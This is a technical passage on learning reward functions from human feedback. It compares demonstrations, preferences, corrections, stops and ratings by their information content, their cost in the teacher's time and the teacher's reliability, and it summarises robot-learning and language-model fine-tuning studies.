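| Correction | Every push the teacher could have given the robot | The robot's planned trajectory, bent to follow the push |
| Stop | Stop the robot, or leave it alone | The path so far followed by standing still, or the whole planned trajectory |
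| Praise or blame | Praise, or blame | What the robot did, or what the teacher expected it to do |

A push changes the robot's position at only one moment, so the software searches for the trajectory closest to the original plan that passes through the new position. The entry for blame accounts for MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people judge a machine against what they have come to expect of it. Even a row of shoes lined up by the door can count as a choice, because somebody made the effort to arrange them.

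The exponential form follows from assuming only that a teacher settles for "good enough", making choices that fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average. Of all the probability distributions with that average shortfall, the exponential one is the most random, so it adds no other assumptions about the teacher. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of $\beta$. When choosing between the tea robot's long route, worth 8, and the rug, worth 4, a teacher with $\beta = 1$ loses 0.07 on average, one with $\beta = 0.1$ loses 1.6, and one who chooses at random loses 2.

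All the signals now provide evidence about the same reward function, so a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities:

$$P(c_1, \ldots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_{\beta_i}(c_i \mid r)$$

Each signal can have its own $\beta_i$. The multiplication is valid only if the answers are independent given the reward function, so a mistake on one question must not make a mistake on the next more likely.

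### How much one answer can reveal

A choice among $N$ options carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, which gives each signal a ceiling:

| Signal | Options | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, or a choice to stop or not | 2 | 1 |
| Replacement for one action, with four available | 4 | 2 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Stop at any of 50 steps, or not at all | 51 | 5.7 |
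| Demonstration of 50 steps, with four actions at each | $4^{50}$ | 100 |

Most of the information in a 100-bit demonstration can't be about the reward function, even though the demonstration appears to be worth 100 preferences. A machine can't learn more about the reward function than it has left to find out. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave their simulated robot 1,000 candidate reward functions. If all of them are equally likely at the start, about 10 bits are enough to identify the right one, so at least 90 of the 100 bits must be about something else.

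Some of the remaining information in a demonstration reflects arbitrary decisions, such as which of two equally good paths to take, and some reflects slips. A teacher who presses keys at random produces a recording with the full 100 bits, none of which are about the reward. But a machine that clones the teacher can use some information that a reward learner can't. If the teacher always passes to the left of a table, the policy can copy that habit even though the right side is just as good. A scale based on reward information therefore undervalues demonstrations for training a policy.

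The useful information also depends on how reliable the teacher is. Suppose the tea robot knows that its owner wants one of four drinks, all equally likely, from a shelf of 16 items. The right drink is worth 4 and everything else is worth 0. The owner can demonstrate by taking an item from the shelf, or can choose between two of the drinks. The formula for information from the previous section gives:

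| Teacher | Bits from a demonstration | Bits from a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable ($\beta = 1$) | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| Unreliable ($\beta = 0.25$) | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The reliable owner takes the right drink from the shelf 78% of the time, so the robot learns a lot from that choice. It learns less from a preference between two drinks, partly because half of the time the owner wants neither. The unreliable owner takes something other than a drink 68% of the time, and the robot then learns nothing about which drink to bring. Asking for a preference avoids this problem because both options are drinks.

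Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in their simulations. When both signals had the same $\beta$, demonstrations were more informative than preferences at high values and less informative at low ones. A shared $\beta$ doesn't make the signals equally reliable, because a choice among thousands of trajectories includes many more wrong options than a choice between two.

### Information per second

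Dividing the information by the teacher's time gives a fairer comparison. Suppose a demonstration takes 30 seconds and a preference takes 10. These times are invented for illustration, but they show how much the division can matter:

| Teacher | Demonstration, bits per 10 seconds | Preference, bits per 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Unreliable | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Demonstrations lose their threefold advantage for the reliable owner, and preferences are now more than four times as efficient as demonstrations for the unreliable one. If we had divided the ceilings by the same times instead, a 50-step demonstration would have scored 33 times as high as a preference.

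The time should include preparation. If the owner needs ten minutes to learn the controls and then gives 20 demonstrations, the practice adds 30 seconds to each one and halves the rate. The result also depends on the interface. In a small user study by Ghosal and colleagues, a demonstration could last only about four seconds (25 steps at six steps per second), while participants could take as long as they liked to give a preference, so the demonstration may well have been the quicker signal.

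Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot could easily account for human time when deciding which signal to request, but their experiments counted only the number of requests. Neither team divided its results by the time real teachers took.

### When the assumed reliability is wrong

Researchers often set $\beta$ to 1 for every signal, or leave it out, which has the same effect. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether this matters, using grids of coloured squares where each colour earned a different reward. They used demonstrations, preferences and stops, and the teacher could stop the robot at any moment along its planned route.

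To estimate $\beta$, the researchers gave the simulated teacher four known reward functions to pursue, collected five answers for each, and found the $\beta$ that made those answers most likely. The robot then used this estimate to learn an unknown reward function from five more answers.

When teachers were less reliable than the default value of 1 implied, using the fitted value led to much better behaviour than using the default, and did about as well as using the true value. When teachers were more reliable, using the default did little harm, so overestimating a teacher's reliability is riskier than underestimating it.

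The tea example shows why. Suppose a teacher who prefers the long route crosses the rug by mistake. A robot that assumes $\beta = 0.1$ gives this choice a probability of 40% under the true rewards, so the mistake is only weak evidence against those rewards. With $\beta = 1$ the probability is 1.8%. With $\beta = 10$ it is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, so the robot will favor almost any other explanation of the choice over the true rewards.

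If the robot underestimates how careful a teacher is, it only learns more slowly. When the robot assumes $\beta = 1$, ten detours in a row make the true rewards about 850 times as likely as a reward of zero everywhere. When it assumes $\beta = 0.1$, the same detours still favour the true rewards, but only by a factor of 6. In the simulations, underestimation made the learned numbers less accurate, but the resulting behaviour was about as good.

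The researchers also gave their simulated teachers systematic faults. Some were short-sighted, some paid too much attention to the most intense moment of a route, and some overestimated the chance of a good outcome. On a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than random, a robot learning from demonstrations by a teacher with the first two faults scored 0.37 with the default $\beta$ and 0.11 with a fitted one. A robot that knew exactly how the teacher was biased scored 0.05. Fitting $\beta$ didn't help in this way with optimistic teachers, whose behaviour didn't resemble that of a noisy but unbiased chooser.

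A fault in the teacher can also affect one signal but not another. An optimist may demonstrate a risky route because they expect it to go well. The same person can still compare two finished routes correctly, because both results are visible.

Seven people took part in the user study. Each gave five demonstrations and five preferences for each of five reward functions shown on screen. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the marker on the screen keep sliding in its last direction unless the participant pressed a key in time. Fitting $\beta$ separately for each signal significantly improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, but made no significant difference for preferences, which participants answered almost perfectly.

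The benefit was largest when the robot could choose which signal to request, because $\beta$ then affects both the choice of question and the interpretation of the answer. In one simulation, the true values of $\beta$ were 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for preferences. A robot that assumed 1 for all three underestimated how good the preferences were, and correcting the values it used to choose questions helped most. In another, the robot assumed 10 for signals whose true values were between 0.1 and 1, and correcting the values it used to interpret answers mattered more.

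These results support measuring the reliability of each signal instead of assuming it. But they don't show that people are generally worse at demonstrating than at comparing, because the researchers built that difference into the controls. The calibration also requires teachers to pursue a reward function that somebody else wrote, which is easy with coloured squares but much harder when the goal is a helpful answer.

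### Six simulated signals

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared more signals on larger tasks. Of its ten simulated environments, six involved controlling a body such as a humanoid or a four-legged walker, one involved sweeping an object with a robot arm, and three involved driving. Programs with access to the true reward acted as the teacher.

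For each environment, the researchers recorded 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, from policies at different stages of training. They then produced six kinds of feedback:

| Signal | How the program produced it | What the reward model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorted returns into ten equal bands | To predict the score |
| Preference | Picked the segment with the higher return, leaving out close pairs | To rank the chosen segment higher |
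| Demonstration | Had a trained expert policy act from a recorded starting point | To rank the expert above random behaviour |
| Correction | Paired the expert's attempt with the original segment | To rank the expert above the original |
| Description | Grouped similar states and actions, and gave each group its average reward | To predict that average |
| Descriptive preference | Picked the better of two such groups | To rank the better group higher |

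They trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then a new policy on each reward model. With error-free feedback, at least one of the other signals usually matched or beat preferences. The two kinds of description generally did best, though demonstrations worked best for a simulated swimmer. In three environments, policies trained with some of the signals matched the expert. But in others, including the swimmer and the four-legged walker, the new policies did much worse than policies trained on the true reward.

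Descriptions had an advantage because the program labeled each group with the average of its true rewards, so the reward model received almost exactly the numbers it was supposed to learn. A person would have to look at thousands of groups of similar joint angles and movements and say how much reward each deserved. The researchers acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect.

They also checked how closely each learned reward followed the true one. In the six environments with simulated bodies, the rewards learned from most signals correlated highly with the true ones, but those learned from demonstrations and corrections did not. The data for these two signals came from an expert's behaviour instead of directly from the rewards. The humanoid still learned to move almost as well as the expert, particularly from demonstrations, despite the low correlation between its learned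 rewards and the true ones. The four-legged walker behaved poorly despite a high correlation. Across all the environments, the correlation predicted performance only weakly.

In the tea robot example, exact advantages rank the first moves in the opposite order from the true rewards, yet they still lead the robot to the best route. A reward model can also be accurate on average but fail in a few states that the robot reaches only after it has learned to seek high scores. Researchers therefore have to train a policy on a reward model to find out whether it is useful.

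Metz and colleagues then added errors to the feedback. They added noise to the underlying returns, which changed some ratings and reversed preferences mainly between similar segments. For demonstrations, they altered the recorded states and actions. Descriptions were the least sensitive, while reward models trained on ratings and preferences became noticeably less accurate. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final behaviour, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that noise kept the model from overfitting to tiny differences.

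The errors in the demonstrations were milder than a clumsy teacher's would be. The program changed individual steps of an expert's recording, so a wrong action never affected the states that followed. In a real demonstration, a wrong action changes the next state and may force the teacher to recover.

When the researchers used fewer answers, preferences deteriorated less than ratings and descriptions did. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the researchers had worked out the rating bands and groups from the full data set. Averaging the reward models from all six signals matched the best single signal for one simulated runner, but did no better than the average signal for a two-legged walker.

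The study gave every signal the same number of examples, but some kinds of example take a teacher longer to give than others. At the invented times used above, 10,000 preferences would take a person about 28 hours and 10,000 demonstrations about 83. The study shows that reward models can learn from many kinds of feedback, but not which kind makes the best use of a teacher's time.

### Five queries or unlimited queries

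*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026) measures how many reward functions remain possible after a given number of answers. The teacher never makes a mistake, so each answer rules out every reward function that contradicts it. In the small grid used for this comparison, the reward depends on two features of the squares, so the possible reward functions form a disc. Each constraint from the teacher's answers cuts a piece off that disc.

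A preference makes one cut, while a demonstration makes one for every alternative action at every state the teacher passes through, because an error-free teacher would have taken a better action if one existed. After five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest area, followed by preferences, corrections and stops.

With unlimited queries, the order becomes preferences, corrections, demonstrations and stops. Demonstrations rank below preferences and corrections because they show only the best route from a starting point. However many times a teacher takes the tea robot round by the hall, the robot never learns whether a half-spilled cup is better than no tea, which it will need to know if somebody locks the hall door. The teacher can answer that question directly by stating a preference. Corrections can also rank two poor routes, but only if both routes start in the same place.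 A stop compares a route only with a shortened version of itself.

*Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards* (Larian, Belsare and colleagues) found the same order for unlimited feedback. It attributes the practical strength of demonstrations to the many comparisons that each one implies.

The reversal is a theoretical result. As the number of queries in the 2026 study rose from 1 to 20, preferences came close to demonstrations after about 15 but never overtook them. The first demonstration had already removed most of the uncertainty, so the next 19 added little. If a demonstration takes three times as long as a preference, five demonstrations take as long as 15 preferences and give nearly the same result. For a teacher who has only half a minute, one demonstration is still much better than three preferences.

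The ranking of feedback types can also depend on the queries. In a second test, a robot had to reach a goal without entering lava. When the researchers picked queries at random, stops worked better than preferences, because the teacher stopped the robot just before the lava. In most random pairs of routes, either both routes touched lava or neither did, so comparing them revealed little about the most important part of the reward.

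The study proves that even unlimited feedback of any kind in one environment can't settle the reward if that environment never exposes a difference that matters in another. For example, no feedback given in a house without a rug can teach the tea robot how bad a rug is. The researchers' algorithm therefore chooses a varied set of environments before it chooses questions. It needed an average of about five environments to cover every constraint with demonstrations, and about nine with stops.

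In their simulation, Metz and colleagues treated a demonstration as one preference for the expert over random behaviour, whereas the 2026 study treated it as proof that each action was at least as good as every alternative. An algorithm can therefore extract a little information or a lot from the same recording, depending on what it assumes about the teacher. The stronger assumption is safe only if the teacher is almost always right.

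### Do people choose this way?

The formula implies that people make many mistakes when two options are close in value and hardly any when they are far apart. People do find near-ties difficult, and the results for fitted values of $\beta$ show that the formula can also accommodate some kinds of bias. But the chance of a misclick or a misunderstood instruction doesn't depend on the size of the gap. If two routes differ by 40 and $\beta = 1$, one misclick counts as much as 57 correct answers that each double the odds. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may understate human error for this reason.

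A simple fix is to assume a minimum error rate. Some earlier simulations gave every preference a 10% chance of being wrong, however obvious the answer. If a robot assumes this error rate, no single answer can change the odds between two reward functions by more than a factor of 9.

Another objection is that people may not judge by total reward, as Knox and colleagues argue for preferences between short clips. This is less damaging, because the formula also works with Q values when the options are single actions, as Jeon and colleagues note. The designer still has to know which quantity people are judging by.

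It is harder to know what options the teacher considered. With a preference, both options are on the screen. With a demonstration, the machine doesn't have to list the options, which helps because no teacher could look through $4^{50}$ trajectories one by one. But Jeon and colleagues warn that if the machine guesses wrongly which options the teacher considered, it can draw worse conclusions about the reward. If the teacher doesn't know that the tea robot can use the garden, the robot will treat the absence of that route from the demonstration as evidence against it.

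Stops show the problem most clearly. Suppose the robot is about to cross the rug, and standing still is worth 0. If the only options are to stop the robot or let it deliver a half-spilled cup worth 4, the formula predicts a stop 1.8% of the time. A robot that doesn't yet know the value of a half-spilled cup will conclude from a stop that it is probably worth less than 0. But the teacher may have stopped the robot to send it round by the hall, for a delivery worth 8. In that case the teacher acted sensibly, and the error comes from leaving the hall route out of the set of options.

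A robot can also learn from which type of signal the teacher chooses. If the teacher could have corrected the robot but stopped it instead, the robot might infer that stopping was the better remedy. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and suggest learning from it. However, the teacher may have pressed the stop button only because it took less effort than steering. The robot would then wrongly infer that stopping was better for the task, unless it also modelled the effort each signal requires, as Korkmaz and Bıyık do for takeovers.

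The formula has no separate term for cognitive load. Load can enter only through $\beta$, on the reasonable assumption that teachers make more mistakes when a signal is harder to give. This is practical because researchers can estimate $\beta$ from answers without asking teachers how they feel. It also captures the effect of load on accuracy, which is the part that directly affects the machine's learning.

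But load and accuracy don't always change together. A conscientious teacher may work harder to maintain the same standard, so $\beta$ stays constant while the strain increases. In Coroiu and colleagues' virtual workshop, prompts made ratings less accurate with no credible difference in reported load. Tired people may also answer more slowly, use a simpler rule or stop answering altogether, and we can't tell these responses apart from a single $\beta$.

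A fixed $\beta$ also ignores changes during a session. If a teacher's $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.1, a robot that measured it at the beginning will give the later answers too much weight, which is more harmful than giving them too little. The mistakes are also not independent, since a lapse of attention can spoil several answers in a row.

Simulations can't show any of this, because a simulated teacher never tires. In the experiments by Metz and colleagues, the program judged the ten-thousandth segment by the same standard as the first. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled only the reliability of each signal, not its cognitive burden or the time it takes. They propose learning the burden and time for each person and each signal.

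### What a single scale omits

In their 2024 framework, Metz and colleagues judge feedback by seven qualities instead of one score. They group these by whether they mainly concern the person, the interface or the model. The qualities include cognitive ease and expressiveness, which is how well the signal lets people convey their knowledge, goals and preferences.

A count of bits measures neither quality. Suppose the tea robot shows its owner two routes that both spill the tea because the robot fills the cup to the brim. Choosing the less messy route may give the reward model nearly a full bit, but it doesn't let the owner point out that the cup is too full. A demonstration with a less full cup would show this at once, if the owner could work the controls.

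The framework also treats every answer as dependent on circumstances such as what the teacher knows, how tired they are, what the interface shows them and how far the machine has progressed. A rating from a rested expert is therefore different evidence from the same rating by a tired beginner. The reward-rational formula can represent part of this difference by using a separate $\beta$ for each person and moment, but someone would have to measure all those values. Even perfect values would not show whether the teacher found the work tolerable enough to continue.

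## Which signal comes first, and how to split a fixed budget

A teacher can combine several signals. The tea robot's owner can show it the long route today, take the controls tomorrow if it drifts towards the rug, and just rate its deliveries after that. Each signal's usefulness depends partly on what the robot can already do, so the order of the signals matters as well as the mix.

### Show, correct, then judge

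Waytowich and colleagues propose a fixed order, which they call the Cycle-of-Learning. The teacher demonstrates the task, then watches and intervenes, then only evaluates. Finally, the machine practises alone, using a reward function it has learned along the way. They based this order on how people ordinarily teach each other. A teacher demonstrates an idea, helps while the student tries it, and offers criticism once the student is getting good.

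The argument for starting with demonstrations is that an untrained robot does very little worth judging. If the tea robot picked among four actions at random, it would complete the three-move route once in 64 attempts on average, so nearly every rating would be low and nearly every comparison would be between two failures. A demonstration would show it all three moves at once. A teacher who intervened instead would have to take over almost immediately and steer most of the way, which amounts to giving a demonstration.

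Later demonstrations mostly repeat what the policy has already learned. If it goes wrong at 5 steps in every 100, a demonstrator still has to perform all 100, but a teacher who intervenes only has to take over around the mistakes. Eventually the policy may perform as well as the teacher, who then can't offer better actions but can still recognise a good result.

The learning targets follow the same order. Waytowich and colleagues would first clone a policy from the demonstrations and infer a reward function from the same recordings. They would start training a critic during the interventions and continue with the teacher's evaluations.

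They suggest three triggers for moving to the next stage: the machine reaches a set level of performance, the teacher runs out of time for the current signal, or the machine's actions have a higher estimated advantage than the teacher's. Comparing advantages would in principle detect when the machine starts choosing better actions than the teacher. But the estimate relies on the learned reward function, which may be wrong, and they didn't test any of the triggers.

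### Twenty landings

*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) tested the first two stages. Four people used a joystick to teach a simulated quadrotor drone to land within half a metre of the centre of a small platform. Each person trained policies from scratch with 4, 8, 12 or 20 episodes. In one condition they demonstrated every landing, in another they only intervened, and in the third they demonstrated the first half of the episodes and intervened in the second half. The policy kept training while they steered, so they could see the effect of a correction soon after making it.

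With 20 episodes, policies trained on the combination landed successfully 90.25% of the time, compared with 76.25% for demonstrations alone. With 8 episodes, the rates were 74.75% and 54.00%. Averaged over all four amounts of training, the combination raised the success rate by 12.81 percentage points and used 32.05% fewer recorded human actions. Interventions alone did worst with 8, 12 and 20 episodes, as we would expect if the drone starts by flying at random.

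The saving was largest with 20 episodes, where the combination used about 1,575 human actions, 38% fewer than demonstrations alone. If the demonstrations were equally long in both conditions, people steered for about 127 steps in each demonstration and only about 31 in each episode with interventions. But they had to watch the rest of each intervention episode, and Goecks and colleagues list this constant supervision as a limitation.

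The estimates are rough because the experiment had only four teachers. The 90.25% has a standard error of 5.63 percentage points. The experiment also tested only an even split, with demonstrations first. The results support adding interventions to demonstrations, but they don't establish the best time to switch, which Goecks and colleagues suspect may vary from one teacher to another.

### One label for a whole attempt

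A much larger robot system combines demonstrations, corrections and judgements. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. It is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

Their training method, RECAP, starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots and tasks. For each new task, the researchers fine-tune the model on demonstrations of that task and then let the robot try it. People label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert also intervenes, as in HG-DAgger. The researchers then retrain a value function and the policy on everything collected so far, and can repeat the cycle.

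| Teacher's input | What the policy learns | What the value function learns |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | To copy the teacher's actions | How long the rest of the task usually takes |
| Corrections | To copy the expert's actions, which always count as good | How long the task takes after a rescue |
| One success or failure label per attempt | Nothing directly | Which situations tend to end in success |

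The outcome label replaces the step-by-step value judgements that people find so hard to make. Software turns it into a reward for every step:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. In a successful attempt, the return from any moment is minus the number of steps left, so with 2,000 steps left it is −2,000. The researchers divide the return by the length of the longest attempts at that task. If those take 10,000 steps, the target becomes −0.2. The value function learns to predict these scaled returns from the camera images and the instruction.

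In any single successful attempt, the value function's training target rises steadily, even while the robot drops a cup and picks it up again. But the value function is trained on many attempts, so if dropping a cup usually leads to long delays or failure, its prediction should fall when the robot drops one.

The change in value over the next 50 steps, which take one second, gives the advantage:

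$$A(s_t, a_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k} + V(s_{t+50}) - V(s_t)$$

For example, suppose the value function predicts that the task will take another 2,000 steps, and a good grasp cuts this to 1,900 within a second (50 steps). Before rescaling, the advantage is −50 − 1,900 + 2,000 = 50, so the robot has saved 50 steps more than it used. If it fumbles for a second and still needs 2,000 steps, the advantage is −50. If it drops something and now needs 2,400, the advantage is −450.

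A value function helps to find mistakes that cause trouble only later. Physical Intelligence's announcement of its model, *π*0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that picks up the coffee holder of an espresso machine at a bad angle and then can't insert it. A value function that has learned to recognise bad grasps would drop at the grasp, before the insertion fails, without anyone pointing out the mistake.

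### How the advantage changes the behaviour

Software compares the advantage with a threshold and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's instructions, so the policy never receives the number itself. The policy then learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, given those words. After training, the researchers prompt it for positive actions only.

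Suppose the tea robot starts towards the hall half the time and over the rug the other half. The advantage estimates are imperfect, so they mark 80% of the moves into the hall and 10% of the moves over the rug as positive. Among all the positive moves, the share that go into the hall is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.89$$

A robot that imitates only positive moves therefore takes the hall 89% of the time instead of 50%, without any new demonstrations.

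The threshold sets how selective this imitation is. The researchers usually set it so that about 40% of the robot's recent attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they counted only about 10% as positive, because the policy trained on demonstrations already succeeded but was slow.

Other methods reduce the influence of bad actions instead of labelling them. Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with one such method, advantage-weighted regression, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All three used the same recordings of the T-shirt task, and RECAP completed by far the most successful folds per hour.

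RECAP counts expert corrections as positive whatever the value function predicts. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which applies RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, uses the same rule. The rule is reasonable if experts always correct well, but Amin and colleagues note that experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and many of the corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded were no better than the robot's own action. The rule may work better with trained operators than with ordinary users.

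### What the extra experience achieved

Adding the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and for a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on both tasks. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

Outcome labels improved performance on the T-shirt task without expert corrections. The researchers collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and successes per hour rose by 50% overall. They left out corrections partly because the robot was approaching the expert's speed, which made it hard for the expert to do better. At this point, Waytowich and colleagues would have the teacher stop intervening and start judging.

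Progress was less steady on box assembly. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice the starting level after the second. Each round had 360 corrected attempts.

These comparisons measure the gain from adding experience, but don't show whether collecting it was the best use of people's time. The policies trained on demonstrations alone didn't receive extra demonstrations to match the hours people spent labelling, correcting and resetting the scene between attempts. For espresso and the varied laundry, the results also don't separate the benefit of corrections from that of outcome labels.

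### How the recipe changed in 2026

RECAP retrains in batches, whereas *RL Token* (2026), which builds on the same family of models, refines the policy through reinforcement learning while the robot practises. People still label each attempt a success or failure and take over when needed. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) adds a world model, a network that predicts future states and value, and passes both predictions to the policy.

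Other researchers dropped the value function altogether. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained robots on five tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box, with up to 96 robots working on one task. The stages follow the order in the Cycle-of-Learning:

| Stage | Average success rate over five tasks |
|---|---|
| After demonstrations | 36.3% |
| After interventions | 81.0% |
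| After learning from their own successes | 97.3% |

In the last stage, people only labelled outcomes, watched for danger and reset the scene. The robots learned by imitating their own successful attempts. When a robot failed, software took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and found the ten most similar stretches in the successful attempts. The policy then trained on those stretches more often. In a test with 16 robots packing phones, this targeting raised success from 64.2% to 86.7%.

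More corrections would not necessarily have worked as well. When the researchers increased the number of robots in the intervention stage, performance levelled off on two tasks and declined on a third, possibly because the operators couldn't watch that many robots properly. By the end, the policies beat six people controlling the robots remotely by 16.7 percentage points on average, so another demonstration would often have been worse than what the robot could do by itself.

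The method beat the researchers' own version of RECAP by 11.5 percentage points, but they ran RECAP for only one round, and Amin and colleagues needed two for box assembly. The method also depends on many successes to copy. With only eight robots, performance on two tasks fell below its starting level. And because the method searches for moments like the last few seconds before a failure, it may miss an earlier cause, such as the badly gripped coffee holder.

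Several teams kept the value function but questioned the labels used to train it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a final outcome doesn't show whether the robot was making progress, standing still or undoing earlier work. A common solution is to assume steady progress. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses labels that rise evenly from 0 to 1 during a successful attempt and stay at 0 throughout a failed one.

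Such labels are least reliable when a robot is recovering from a mistake, according to *UR-VC* (2026), which proposes a way to correct them. A policy trained with the corrected labels folded garments successfully in 142 of 180 attempts, compared with 131 for one trained on the same demonstrations without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) tries to capture small errors by learning from the moments when a robot retries something.

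*Event2Reward* (2026) instead adds relative judgements about whether an event moved the task forwards or backwards. Such a judgement is easier to give than an exact value for a half-folded shirt, much as a preference is easier to give than a score. With the same amount of training, policies trained this way did better on 40 simulated tasks and six real ones.

A team can also choose which mistakes to collect. *RePO-VLA* (2026) deliberately causes slips and misplaced objects, then records how a person recovers from them. This gives more examples of rare failures than waiting for the robot to make them. The paper also compares its method with part of RECAP, but cautions that the results don't show either to be better overall.

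Finally, spoken advice can replace some of the steering. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a newer model made a reasonable but incomplete attempt at putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such sessions, the company trained a second policy to generate the instructions, so the robot could do the task alone.

The same model succeeded as often as the separate RECAP models for laundry, espresso and boxes, and was sometimes faster. Its training data included recordings made while training those models, with notes on the speed and quality of each attempt. Human work on a specialist robot can therefore help train a general one later, which makes it harder to say what a single demonstration or label is worth.

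### Demonstrations or preferences for a language model

Researchers have measured the split more directly with language models, because they can train the same model many times on different mixtures. For *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) fine-tuned models more than 1,000 times, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. They divided each budget between demonstrations, used for supervised fine-tuning, and preferences, used mainly for DPO. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the examples. The four tasks were summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

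Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, a larger share of preferences generally led to better results. The split could matter more than the number of examples. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations.

But dropping demonstrations entirely hurt results, particularly in mathematics. The untrained model often answered a problem with just a word or phrase, and training on preferences alone did little to teach it to work step by step in the required format. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold start problem. Starting with demonstrations, using less than 10% of the budget, fixed it and improved results on mathematical and similar benchmarks by 15% to 20%.

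The formula behind DPO helps to explain why, because the best policy only rescales the original model's probabilities. Suppose the original model works step by step in one answer out of 1,000, and such answers score 4 points higher than the rest. With $\kappa = 1$, training on preferences multiplies the odds of a step-by-step answer by $e^4$, or about 55, which raises their share to only about 5%. If a few demonstrations first raise the share to one half, the same preferences then raise it to 98%.

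A smaller $\kappa$ weakens the pull of the original model, and in the experiments it slightly improved performance on mathematics, but demonstrations helped far more. The drone that learned only from interventions had a similar problem, because feedback on a machine's behaviour can't help much if the machine almost never does anything right.

The cold-start problem doesn't always occur. Raghavendra and colleagues mention recent models that improved their reasoning through reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning. In their own tests, larger models also learned stylistic tasks, such as summarising, from preferences alone when given enough examples.

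### When one example costs more than another

A budget counted in examples treats a demonstration and a preference as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis at different prices for two of the tasks, mathematics and following instructions. They had generated their mathematics data with the language model GPT-4o, at $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference, a price ratio of about 2 to 1. They also simulated demonstration-to-preference price ratios of 10 to 1, 5 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 5.

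If a demonstration costs ten times as much as a preference, $20 split evenly could buy 1,000 demonstrations at one cent each and 10,000 preferences at a tenth of a cent each. At most of the price ratios, the best plan was to buy some demonstrations first and spend most of the remaining money on preferences. Spending heavily on demonstrations was worthwhile only when the budget was small or a demonstration cost much less than a preference.

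Earlier estimates put human demonstrations at $0.50 to $1.00 each and human preferences at $0.67 each, so the two prices are similar. But prices depend on the task. Writing a correct solution to a hard problem could take far longer than choosing between two finished ones, though choosing can also be expensive if the annotator has to check every step.

All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the best mix might differ for much larger ones. GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful answers, and it may have favoured some styles over others. The study also left out methods with a separate reward model, and those methods might learn more from the same preferences.

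### People or a language model as the teacher

A language model can also supply the preferences. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares what the same budget buys from people and from language models. It estimates the cost of a human comparison at $1.30. A synthetic comparison, in which one language model writes two answers and another chooses between them, cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. For helpfulness, $1,000 therefore buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

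The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on helpfulness and summarising, with budgets from $100 to $1,000. They used each comparison twice, first to train the model to imitate the chosen answer, then to train it on the pair through DPO. A separate language model judged the trained models' answers against reference answers.

Human data never outperformed synthetic data at equal cost. Synthetic data gave most of its benefit in the first few hundred dollars, then stopped helping or did harm. For example, Olmo-3 beat the reference answers on helpfulness 87.6% of the time at its best, but only 79.4% after training on $1,000 of synthetic data. Meanwhile, the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

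Models trained on human data improved more slowly but for longer. With $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, the best human data set for helpfulness overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. Human data never overtook the best synthetic result for summaries. Qwen-2.5 became worse at summarising when trained on a small amount of human data. Its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 comparisons and took about 6,000 to recover.

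Combining the two sources didn't help much either. The researchers spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data, and on average no mixture beat the better single source. Synthetic comparisons cost so much less that even a 90% share for human data would have bought about 14 synthetic comparisons for every human one.

Human data sets also differ in how the preferences were collected. One data set inferred them from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models less helpful. Votes partly reflect humour and visibility, and popular comments are not written like an assistant's answers. The human data set that eventually gave better results than synthetic data came from annotators with explicit guidelines.

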